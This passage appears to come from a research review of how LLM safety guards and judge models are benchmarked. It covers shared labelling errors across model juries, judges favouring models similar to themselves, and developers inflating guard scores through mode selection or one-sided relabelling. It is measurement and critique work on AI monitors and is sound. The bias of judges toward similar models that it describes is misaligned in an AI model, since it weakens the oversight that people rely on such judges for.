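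A guard can conform to a policy without preventing harm. *SafePyramid* (2026) notes that DynaBench, a benchmark for guards that take policies as input, includes rules such as "Never use emojis". A guard that caught every emoji would conform perfectly to that rule without protecting anyone. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) treats compliance as a separate task from safety, with its own benchmark of about 60,000 cases. Machlovi and colleagues similarly distinguish reliability from safety. A moderation system that blocks keywords exactly as intended is reliable, but they would still call it unsafe if it suppressed legitimate questions.

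### When conformity answers the charge of circularity

Pointing out that labels express a policy doesn't by itself answer the charge of circularity, because a guard can copy the labelling model's errors in applying that policy. The formula for shared errors already assumed a fixed policy. The only way to define these errors away is to treat whatever the model labels as unsafe as a violation of the policy, and everything else as compliant. The score then measures how well the guard copies that model, as the sceptics said.

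This answer works only under three conditions. The developers have to publish the policy, or nobody else can check whether a verdict follows from it. Someone other than the labelling model has to apply the policy to produce the reference labels, so that the model's misreadings can count as errors. And the developers have to report the result as conformity to that policy, because readers who see a "safety" score will assume that it is evidence about harm. Existing tests vary in how well they meet these conditions.

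| Test | Is the policy public? | Who applied it? | How the developers present the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's multi-policy test | No | Not stated | Accuracy under several policies |
| WildGuardTest | Harm categories and a definition of refusal | Three people, with a GPT-4 check | Detection of harm and refusals |
| CourtGuard's collection of attacks | Yes, a policy from the industry group MLCommons | Three people | Accuracy against a "gold standard" |
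| Praharaj and Kasundra's generated set | Yes, Meta's taxonomy | Language models | Accuracy against a "gold standard" |

OpenAI describes its score most accurately, but it doesn't publish the internal policies it tests with. It also used internal policies to test gpt-oss-safeguard on the OpenAI Moderation set, adapting one to allow for changes since 2022, and the guard's F1 was 82.9. An outsider can't tell how many of the remaining errors are the guard's and how many come from differences between the current policies and the one used to label the data.

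CourtGuard's collection comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The annotators applied a published policy and agreed with a kappa of 0.786, well above the figures for harm on WildGuardTest, though on different items. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard got 91.9% of these items right. Suleymanov and colleagues say they expected it to do well because its instructions followed the same MLCommons taxonomy that the annotators used. That is a sensible way to read a conformity score, and it would also apply to the other guards in the comparison, many of which were trained on different policies.

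Holders of this view can fairly answer the complaint that conformity is a modest thing to measure by pointing out that a written policy can be inspected and disputed. Someone who thinks a rule is too broad can quote it, propose better wording and run the test again. People can only infer a labelling model's idea of safety from large numbers of verdicts, because it isn't written down. CourtGuard also cites the rule behind each verdict, including when it overrules a human label. In a trial on 33 privacy and copyright cases, a legal expert reviewed its reasoning and agreed with it in 31 (93.9%). The expert saw the system's answer first, though, which may have raised the agreement.

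A model may also cite a rule that didn't cause its verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to interpret. After Li and colleagues deleted the violated rule, some models still output "unsafe", presumably because they were relying on something else.

The reply is also a problem for the strongest form of the view, because a person needs some idea of harm that doesn't come from a policy in order to dispute that policy. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that a guard like theirs is only as good as its policy, and that a badly designed policy could lead to over-censorship. OpenAI says that it adjusts its policies as it learns more about the risks of a new model in use. Both assume that a policy can be wrong about harm, which would be impossible if "unsafe" had no meaning outside a policy. The reply doesn't refute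 the weaker claim that a benchmark score can only compare verdicts with labels made under some standard. Finding out whether the standard prevents harm would require looking at what people do with the replies that a guard lets through, which guard benchmarks don't record.

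## Do several labelling models make independent errors?

A labelling model will get some items wrong, whether the benchmark is supposed to measure harm or conformity to a policy, and a guard trained on its labels may repeat the mistakes. The usual remedy is a jury of several models, which can correct one member's mistake only if most of the others don't make the same one. The jury for ExpGuard used models from three developers, whereas Qwen's used only Qwen models.

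### How much a jury can correct

Suppose three labelling models each get 10% of items wrong. If their errors are independent, a given pair is wrong while the third model is right on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9% of items. There are three pairs, so exactly two models are wrong on 2.7% of items, and all three are wrong on another 0.1%. The majority label is therefore wrong on 2.8% of items. If the models always err on the same items, the majority label is wrong on 10%, which is no better than a single model.

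Real juries probably fall in between. Suppose that on half of all items the three models give the same label, which is wrong 10% of the time, and that on the other half they err independently. The majority is then wrong on half of 10% plus half of 2.8%, or 6.4%. Adding more models would hardly help, because even though nine would cut the error rate on the independent half to below 0.1%, the other half would still contribute 5 percentage points to the overall rate.

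Unrelated models can also make the same errors, because some items mislead all of them. Suppose a tenth of the items are misleading, and each model gets 80% of those wrong but only 2% of the rest. Each model's overall error rate is then 9.8%, while a majority vote of three is wrong on 9.1% of items and a majority vote of fifteen on 10.0%. The vote of fifteen does worse than a single model because it is wrong on nearly all the misleading items.

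Voting removes many of the mistakes peculiar to one juror but keeps those that most jurors make, and other models may well make those too. The table applies the accuracy formula for shared errors to a benchmark labelled by the jury with the 6.4% error rate. All three guards have a true accuracy of 90%.

| Guard | Items on which guard and label are both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of one juror | 5.95% | 95.5% |
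| Copy of a fourth model that gives the same common verdicts | 5.14% | 93.9% |
| Guard with errors independent of the jury's | 0.64% | 84.9% |

The copy of the fourth model learned nothing from the jury, yet it scores nine points higher than an equally accurate guard with independent errors. Checking that no juror helped to train a guard therefore does not rule out an inflated score.

### Measuring how alike the errors are

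Raw agreement is a poor guide to shared errors, because two labellers that are each 90% accurate will agree on 82% of safe-or-unsafe items even if their errors are independent. A measure called error consistency, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of items on which the two are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. The result is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the labellers always err together. In the example where half the items draw a common verdict, any two jurors are right or wrong together on 91% of items, so their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

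*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. The extended measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. For two-way labels without probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models that resemble them, using 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure the model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge, and the judge marked the free-text answers without an answer key. Across nine judges, the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models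 should get good marks and also resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for it. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Replacing a jury's members with stronger models should therefore produce fewer wrong labels, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be common to the whole jury.

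### The effect of a shared developer

Developers who want a varied jury usually pick models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps, using multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM. When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% of the time. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%.

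These rates were 6.6 percentage points higher on Hugging Face and 2.2 points higher on HELM when two models shared a developer, after controlling for accuracy. This increase is small compared with the overlap between models from different developers. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Like Goel and colleagues, they found more overlap among more accurate models.

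These percentages don't apply directly to safety labels. Two wrong verdicts on a safe-or-unsafe question always match, so we need to know how often both models are wrong at once, which these percentages don't show. A third dataset is closer to safety labelling because it requires judgement. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings themselves. For models of average accuracy from different developers, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65. Sharing a developer added 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Errors in the human ratings may have inflated the correlation. If a person rates a good résumé too low, every model that rates it correctly will appear to make the same error.

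Using a judge from another model family is still a sensible precaution, though the leaderboard figures suggest that it removes only a small part of the shared error. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a DeepSeek model to build safety training data and Llama Guard to evaluate the results.

### Fifteen models and Colombian law

When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

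Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help, which is true in comparison with the best model. On average, the models were wrong on about 25% of questions, and the vote was wrong on about 16%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority of 15 such models would have been wrong on only about 2%.

Faulty questions may explain some of the shared errors. Two of the ten hardest questions referred to a document the models had not been given, another depended on a very recent court ruling, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A faulty question or answer key makes models appear to share an error even when they have all reasoned well.

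Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they take as a sign that shared ability matters more than shared training. This doesn't contradict the developer effect that Kim and colleagues found, because the grouping used raw agreement, which includes agreement on correct answers. Even if their errors were independent, Opus and Gemini would have agreed on at least 79% of the questions because both are usually right.

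Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers can be checked. A safety label often can't be checked until someone has written a policy and applied it to the item, so researchers have mostly measured how often safety judges disagree, without establishing which ones are wrong.

### How often safety judges disagree

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues had six models from five developers judge GPT-4o-mini's replies. On 56 English replies to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.60. On 300 replies about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, pairs agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than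 chance.

One judge could account for most of that second result. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the 300 replies unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice, while the other five judges labelled most of them safe. Haiku is in 5 of the 15 pairs of judges. If it had labelled 79% of the replies unsafe and the others had labelled none unsafe, the average agreement between pairs would have been 74%.

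A jury of these six would outvote Haiku almost every time. But Haiku may have been applying a stricter rule rather than making mistakes, and a vote can't show which rule is right. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to settle this. GPT-4o-mini appears to have passed all 300 of its own replies, but three other judges were nearly as lenient, so this isn't clear evidence that it favours its own replies.

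Agreement was much lower among the smaller judges in *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026), which tested a safety patch for fine-tuned models. Three open models judged the replies: a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, a Llama model with 8 billion and a Gemma model with 4 billion. Over 275,966 replies, Qwen and Llama agreed on 53.5%, Llama and Gemma on 49.0%, Qwen and Gemma on 36.2%, and all three on 22.4%. Each question had two possible verdicts, such as "refusal" or "accept", so coin tosses would have produced 50% agreement in pairs and 25% among all three.

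Those figures pool 15 benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and needless refusals, so agreement on harmful requests alone may differ. Some verdicts were probably also unusable, because the published rates imply that no two of the three judges agreed on about 6% of items, which is impossible if every judge gives one of two labels. The judges must still have made many mistakes. When two judges conflict on a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, so Qwen and Gemma must have had an average error rate of at least 32%.

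The choice of judge changed the direction of some results. With labels set by majority vote, the patch raised the average safety score of four fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model by 3.5 points. With a single judge, the score rose by 2.0 points under Llama, fell by 3.0 under Qwen and fell by 22.0 under Gemma. These single-judge figures leave out one of the four versions. Han and Takahashi treat the majority label as the best available and the size of the gains as only a rough indication.

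### Why low agreement doesn't rule out shared errors

Judges who disagree this much can still have many errors in common, because an agreement rate covers all the items and the shared errors may be concentrated in a small group of them. Suppose three models label 1,000 items, of which 100 involve a kind of harm that all three mislabel as safe. On the other 900, each model errs independently 20% of the time. Any two models then agree on only 71% of the items, and each model gets 280 wrong. A majority vote reduces the wrong labels to about 194, but these still include all 100 shared errors, which now make up just over half of the total.

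Han and Takahashi's data contain a hint of this pattern. They had another model check samples of the majority labels. On HarmBench, it agreed more often with labels on which the three judges had been unanimous (90.5%) than with those on which they had split (71.1%). On CySecBench, a set of requests about cyberattacks, it agreed with only 11 of 28 unanimous labels (39%) and 53% of the split ones. The sample is tiny and the checker was itself a model, so this doesn't show that the unanimous labels were wrong. It does suggest that unanimous labels aren't always reliable when the judges often disagree.

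### Keeping only the items on which models agree

Discarding the items on which models disagree, as many developers do, can make a blind spot the models share a larger part of the dataset. In the invented example, keeping only the unanimous items would leave about 568 of the 1,000, and 107 of those would have wrong labels. This 18.9% error rate is barely lower than the 19.4% from a majority vote on all the items, while the unrecognised harms would grow from 10% of the dataset to 18%.

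*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a consensus filter of this kind from Apple. Several language models re-judge each training item, which already has a label. The developers discard an item if the models reach no majority, or if a confident majority contradicts the existing label. They also discard any item labelled unsafe that the models don't flag, apparently whatever the models' confidence.

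With two labels and an odd number of judges there is always a majority, so most of the filtering probably comes from conflicts with the existing label. The rule for unsafe items is more worrying because, along with harmless text that the generator mislabelled, it will discard disguised or borderline requests that the judges failed to recognise, and the guard will have no chance to learn from those requests.

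Ilin and colleagues use a second filter to find difficult examples. They train a small model on the data, drop the 20% of examples that it predicts worst, and then select examples of above-average difficulty from the rest. This is a reasonable attempt to separate hard examples from mislabelled ones, but the filter can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the small model fails to predict. The 20% cutoff is a rule of thumb.

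Cleaning can improve a guard. When Ilin and colleagues used a related method to remove training examples that a model persistently failed to fit, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat and from 0.83 to 0.87 on WildGuard's data. People labelled most of both test sets, so many of the removed examples were probably mislabelled or otherwise unhelpful.

In a test set, the same kind of filtering removes the items that distinguish good guards from poor ones. The Colombian law test is an extreme example. It had 95 questions that all 15 models answered correctly and 5 that they all got wrong. If a benchmark kept only the questions on which every model gave the same answer, it would contain at most those 100, and every model would get the same score. On the full test, the models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%.

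Developers can also filter for agreement without discarding the hard items. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard to point out the words that make a prompt unsafe. They asked GPT-4o-mini why a prompt was safe, and separately why the same prompt was unsafe. They kept the words it picked out only if it accepted the premise that matched the dataset's label and rejected the other one. A prompt that failed this check stayed in the training data with its original label but no word labels. They report that this method generalises better than using word labels from a jury. However, it depends on the dataset's label being right, and in WildGuard's training data most of those labels came from GPT-4, which has the same developer as GPT-4o-mini.

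### Measuring the overlap on safety labels

None of these studies measures how often labelling models make the same mistakes about safety. Doing so would require labels from people who had not seen any model's verdict, and verdicts from several models on the same items under the same written policy. Researchers could then count how often each pair of models is wrong together, and compare pairs from one developer with pairs from different developers. On 1,000 items, two models that each erred 10% of the time would share about 10 errors if their errors were independent, and about 55 if they shared a single verdict on half the items and erred independently on the rest. Researchers could easily tell these cases apart with 1,000 items, but they would need many more to detect a developer effect as small as the one on the leaderboards.

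Wrong human labels would also have to be accounted for, since each one makes every model that is right appear to share an error. One solution would be to have two separate groups of people label every item, and to score one model of each pair against the first group's labels and the other model against the second's. Random human mistakes would then no longer look like errors that the models share. The results would also have to be broken down by type of harm, because the models in a jury that is reliable on threats of violence might still make the same mistakes on financial advice.

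## How much does a score depend on whose policy set the labels?

A guard built for one policy can lose points on a benchmark labelled under another, and Qwen3Guard shows how large this effect might be. Its "controversial" label counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, while the model and the test items stay the same. Switching the 8-billion-parameter version from strict to loose mode raises its F1 on ToxicChat from 68.9 to 82.8 and lowers its F1 on Aegis from 91.4 to 76.0.

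### One guard, two settings

The table gives the F1 scores that Qwen reported on the seven shared prompt sets. PolyGuard-Qwen is a multilingual guard from another group, and NemoGuard is NVIDIA's guard from the Aegis 2.0 project.

| Guard | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 91.4 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 86.2 |
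| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 76.0 | 82.5 | 85.6 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode for each set | 91.4 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 90.3 | 86.3 | 88.1 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 87.0 |
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 80.7 | 88.9 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 72.1 | 70.8 | 85.8 |
| NemoGuard | 81.4 | 86.8 | 81.6 | 98.5 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 75.6 | 82.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.8 | 70.6 | 73.0 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 73.5 | 51.3 | 75.9 |
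| ShieldGemma-27B | 69.0 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 84.4 | 57.3 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 70.0 |

Qwen reports only the 90.0 as Qwen3Guard's average and notes that this figure uses the better mode for each benchmark. In either fixed mode, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen's. Choosing the mode for each benchmark adds 3.7 points, three times the gap between PolyGuard-Qwen and WildGuard, and moves Qwen3Guard from second place to first.

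The controversial label raises the average only when the better mode is used for each set. Qwen trained two 4-billion-parameter guards, one without the label and one with it. The guard without it averages 85.8, while the guard with it averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode for each set.

Other guards would gain from a similar choice. Taking the better of WildGuard and NemoGuard on each set gives an average of 88.6, although each guard alone averages below 86.

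Qwen can fairly argue that operators know their own policies and can choose the mode that fits. The differences between modes on ToxicChat and Aegis are far too large to be due to chance. The 90.0 average is a reasonable estimate of how the guard performs for operators who choose well, but it isn't comparable with the averages of guards that used one setting throughout. Qwen also picked the modes by their test scores. It would have been fairer to pick them from each benchmark's written guidelines or on separate data.

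Astroware AI, the developer of HaloGuard, made the opposite choice in *HaloGuard 1.0*, listing only strict-mode scores for Qwen3Guard in its comparison. As a result, the smaller HaloGuard, which averages 90.9, leads the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard by 4.7 points instead of 0.9. On ToxicChat, the larger HaloGuard beats the best rival score in that comparison by 8.9 points but Qwen3Guard's loose-mode score by only 1.7.

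The setting matters much less for responses. On seven response benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-8B averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, and choosing the better mode for each benchmark raises the average only to 83.9. WildGuard, the best of the other models, averages 79.9, so Qwen3Guard's lead on responses doesn't depend on the choice of mode.

### Policy or class balance?

Qwen attributes the reversal between benchmarks to their policies, because Aegis has stricter rules than ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. But the benchmarks also differ in their share of unsafe prompts, which can cause a reversal even when the policies are the same.

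A hypothetical guard behaves the same way on every set. It labels 70% of unsafe prompts and 1% of safe ones unsafe, and another 25% of unsafe prompts and 12% of safe ones controversial. The table shows the scores it would get on three of the sets, based on Rao and colleagues' counts.

| Set | Share of unsafe prompts | Invented guard, loose → strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose → strict |
|---|---|---|---|
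| ToxicChat | 13% | 79 → 67 | 82.8 → 68.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 81 → 85 | 81.3 → 68.8 |
| Aegis | 65% | 82 → 94 | 76.0 → 91.4 |

Class balance alone could explain the contrast between ToxicChat and Aegis. Most ToxicChat prompts are safe, so most of the controversial ones are safe too, and flagging them lowers precision a lot. In Aegis, most of the controversial prompts are unsafe, so flagging them improves the score.

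It can't explain the result on OpenAI Moderation, where strict mode raises the invented guard's score but lowers Qwen3Guard's by 12.5 points. If Qwen used the same items as Rao and colleagues, no fixed set of rates would fit both OpenAI Moderation and Aegis. Qwen3Guard could get its two scores on OpenAI Moderation only by calling a larger share of safe prompts than of unsafe prompts controversial, and its scores on Aegis only by doing the opposite. That fits Qwen's explanation, but the sets also contain different kinds of text. OpenAI's has web and model-generated text, while Aegis has requests to a chatbot.

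### Policy, difficulty or lack of skill?

Comparing guards raises the same problem, because very different guards can get the same F1. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 97.2 on HarmBench, which means it caught about 95% of the prompts, but only 51.3 on ToxicChat. It would get that ToxicChat score if it caught 95% of the toxic prompts and flagged about a quarter of the safe ones, or if it raised no false alarms and missed about two-thirds of the toxic prompts.

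Separate tests by Suleymanov and colleagues suggest that misses are the main problem. On 270 ToxicChat conversations, Llama Guard 4 caught 44% of the unsafe ones, although these tests covered the chatbot's replies as well as the prompts. Policy may explain some of the misses, because Llama Guard's categories include hatred of protected groups but not ordinary insults, which ToxicChat's annotators could mark as toxic. Real users' messages may also be harder to judge than HarmBench's hand-written requests. But NemoGuard scores 75.6 on the same set, so Llama Guard 4 may be worse at judging such messages.

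Guards also tend to do well on their own developers' benchmarks. WildGuard leads NVIDIA's NemoGuard by 7.3 points on WildGuardTest and trails it by 6.1 on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0. A shared policy and training data from the same project are both likely reasons. The pattern doesn't always hold, since WildGuard beats NemoGuard by 8 points on the first Aegis set.

Policy is a more convincing explanation when a test covers something that most guards were not designed to catch. Qwen's Chinese evaluation includes its own set of 1,412 prompts on politically sensitive topics, 862 of them labelled harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B scores 88.6 on this set, PolyGuard-Qwen 48.3 and NemoGuard 5.7. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 76. As one of only three sets in the Chinese prompt average, it accounts for most of Qwen3Guard's 16.7-point lead over PolyGuard-Qwen. On the other two sets, the lead averages 4.9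 points.

HaloGuard's developers avoided such a mismatch by leaving out RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark. Their guard looks for requests for harmful help, so it correctly passes an obscene insult aimed at the chatbot. Qwen3Guard's scores suggest it treats much of this language as controversial. Its 8-billion-parameter version scores 92.1 on the English part of RTP-LX in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode.

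In *Safety-Flag*, Hu ran four guards on the same items from six benchmarks, with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items from each. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma-9B missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which has 14 categories of harm. Its own policy covers only four types, so some of its misses are items its developers never asked it to catch. Measuring skill would require scoring each guard only on the harms its policy covers.

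Another check is to compare different sizes of one guard, which share a policy. Suleymanov and colleagues gave three sizes of ShieldGemma the same four-part policy and 50 replies that experts had confirmed as harmful. The 2-billion-parameter version flagged 34% of the replies, the 9-billion version flagged none, and the 27-billion version flagged 46%. Policy can't explain those differences. The 9-billion version's score may come from how the researchers ran it, since it and the 27-billion version have almost identical averages in Qwen's tests.

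### HaloGuard's review of its own failures

Relabelling keeps a benchmark's items fixed and changes the standard for judging them. In July 2026, Astroware AI reported a review of 1,420 items on which HaloGuard's verdict differed from the benchmark's label. The reviewers, whom the company doesn't identify, judged each item against the written constitution the company had used to generate HaloGuard's training data. They decided that the benchmark was wrong on 731 items (51.5%), that HaloGuard was wrong on 648, and that 41 were too ambiguous to settle. After correction, the smaller HaloGuard model's F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953, and its miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

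The developers call the corrected figures a conservative lower bound because they reviewed only some of the failures and still counted ambiguous cases as errors. But the figures may be too high, because the guard is also scored as correct when it makes the same mistake as the label, and a review of failures misses those items.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 80 have wrong labels. A guard gets 100 items wrong, including 40 of those 80. The guard and the label disagree on 100 items. The label is wrong on 40 of these and the guard is wrong on the other 60. The guard's measured accuracy is 90%, which happens to be its true accuracy. If reviewers examine those 100 disagreements and make no mistakes, they will correct 40 labels and the score will rise to 94%. The 40 items that both the guard and the label got wrong will still count as correct.

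As before, g is the guard's error rate and c is the rate of shared errors. Even a perfect review of the failures gives an accuracy of 1 − g + c, which is higher than the true accuracy of 1 − g by c. Such a review can only raise the score, because each correction turns a failure into a success.

A further problem is that the constitution may be more permissive than the benchmarks' policies. Reviewers attributed 77% of the misses to the benchmark, but only 3% of the false alarms. The developers conclude that cautious annotators had labelled harmless prompts as harmful. A more permissive constitution would produce the same asymmetry, because a guard that followed it would pass many prompts labelled unsafe in the benchmarks. HaloGuard's scores are consistent with this explanation. The smaller version outscores every other guard in its comparison on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation but trails Qwen3Guard-8B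 by 4.7 points on Aegis, which has stricter rules.

The developers' examples include both kinds of disagreement. One benchmark labelled "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, which looks like a plain mistake. Another example is a request for a stand-up routine about women, which the constitution allows but a policy against stereotypes might not.

The corrected fall in the false-alarm rate, from 4.3% to 3.2%, is also hard to explain, because reviewers excused very few false alarms. The developers attribute it to misses that were relabelled as safe, which enlarged the pool of safe prompts. To account for the fall, the pool would have had to grow by about 30%. Even if every miss had been relabelled, that much growth would require roughly three unsafe prompts for every safe one, but the seven public sets together contain more safe prompts than unsafe ones. The corrected rates may come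 from a different test, or from averaging across benchmarks in a way the developers don't explain.

The developers published both sets of scores and accepted 97% of the reviewed false alarms as HaloGuard's own errors. But they corrected the labels only when scoring HaloGuard. The other guards' scores still use the original labels, so HaloGuard's 0.953 can't be compared with them.

### CourtGuard's audit

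Suleymanov and colleagues avoided that last problem when they audited the benchmarks they had used to test CourtGuard, their system of debating models. They reviewed items on which CourtGuard had found a violation of its MLCommons or OpenAI policy, or had otherwise disagreed with the label. They changed a label only if all three people reviewing it agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They flipped 22 of 150 labels from BeaverTails (14.67%) and 39 of 270 from ToxicChat (14.44%), then rescored every system on all 1,785 items from eight datasets.

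| System | Correct before the audit | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS, one round of debate | 1,523 | 1,619 | 96 |
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS, two rounds | 1,527 | 1,619 | 92 |
| WildGuard | 1,499 | 1,569 | 70 |
| Vote of three Llama judges | 1,529 | 1,593 | 64 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1,348 | 1,400 | 52 |
| xGuard | 1,014 | 1,022 | 8 |

Before the audit, the vote of three Llama judges was two items ahead of the better CourtGuard version, but afterwards it was 26 behind. The audit procedure favoured CourtGuard, though CourtGuard may still deserve the lead. The auditors looked only at CourtGuard's disagreements with the labels, so they never corrected a wrong label that CourtGuard had matched. A rival that judged such an item correctly is still marked wrong. The auditors also saw CourtGuard's argument before deciding, and experiments with other annotators have shown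 that a model's suggestion can strongly sway people's labels.

The rivals' gains are still evidence for the new labels. CourtGuard's gain of 96 means that at least 96 labels changed. If exactly 96 changed, WildGuard matched 83 of the new labels (86%), Llama Guard 4 matched 74 (77%) and xGuard matched 52 (54%). These rates are close to the three guards' accuracy on the whole audited collection (88%, 78% and 57%), so the new labels fit the guards' verdicts about as well as the other labels did. If the old labels had been right, these guards would probably have matched them much more often.

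The auditors were often applying a different rule from the original annotators, or judging a different part of the conversation, so a flipped label doesn't mean that the annotators were careless. Suleymanov and colleagues refer to "label noise" but also state that a flip doesn't imply that the original benchmark was wrong. Some ToxicChat conversations, for example, had an empty reply. A toxic prompt can still deserve its label, but a system that judges the reply should call it safe. Other flips came from differences between the benchmarks' categories and the two policies.

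### What a fair relabelling would need

Many old labels are probably wrong. In one example from the audit, a chatbot recommended cinnamon and raw egg as a treatment for diabetes, and the benchmark had marked the reply safe. BeaverTails' annotators agreed on only about 82% of items, so some of its majority labels are bound to be mistakes. A developer who finds such errors has good reason to correct them, and a guard that catches the diabetes advice shouldn't lose a point for it.

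Hu's label check in *Safety-Flag* used a better procedure. Two AI models relabelled 150 items from six benchmarks without seeing the existing labels, and nobody had selected the items because a particular guard had failed on them. The models agreed with the existing labels with kappas of 0.87 and 0.89, which on balanced items means each disputed about 6% of the labels. That is less than half CourtGuard's flip rate on BeaverTails, although most of the items came from other datasets. Because the judges were models, the check could still miss labelling errors that models also make.

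A fair relabelling would need people who had no part in building the guard and who didn't see its verdict, its reasoning or the old label. There are only two possible answers, so a reviewer who knows that an item was scored as a failure could work out the guard's verdict from the old label.

The reviewers would also need a random sample of the guard's successes, mixed in with the failures. Suppose a guard fails on 1,000 of 10,000 items, and reviewers find 10 wrong labels in a sample of 500 successes. At that 2% rate, about 180 of the 9,000 successes are probably errors that the guard shares with the labels, which should lower the corrected accuracy by 1.8 points. With a sample of this size, the true deduction could be from about 0.9 to 3.3 points. When several guards are compared, the reviewers should check failures and successes from all of them and apply the new labels to every score.

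Finally, the developers should settle on the policy before anyone looks at the disputed items. To find mistakes in an existing benchmark, reviewers need the rules that its annotators used. If a developer prefers other rules, applying them creates a new benchmark, and a higher score on it doesn't show that the old labels were wrong.

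## How guards and judges fare on labels made without them

If a guard's score measured only agreement with a labelling model, it should drop when the labels come from another source. Published results are mixed. Some student models do about as well as their teachers on labels the teachers didn't supply, but some of the best-known guards miss most of the harmful text in newer tests.

A low score on a new test can have other causes, though. The guard's training data may have included the older tests' prompts or close copies of them (contamination), making its earlier scores too high. The new text may be unlike the text the guard learned from (distribution shift), or the new labels may follow a different policy. Any of these can lower a score even if people labelled all the training data.

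### WildGuard against its main teacher

GPT-4 is long out of date, but its 2024 results are still useful for comparing a student model, WildGuard, with its main teacher. Rao and colleagues scored both on five public prompt sets, where people had assigned most of the labels or written the prompts to be harmful. They also scored OpenAI's Moderation API, which had labelled a small part of WildGuard's training data.

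| F1 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 84.4 | 100 | 100 | 84.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 25.4 | 79.0 | 31.9 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 41.8 |

A perfect copy of GPT-4 would have averaged 84.6, so WildGuard did more than imitate it. Circular test labels can't explain WildGuard's lead, because GPT-4's small part in checking ToxicChat's labels would have helped GPT-4 at least as much as its student, WildGuard.

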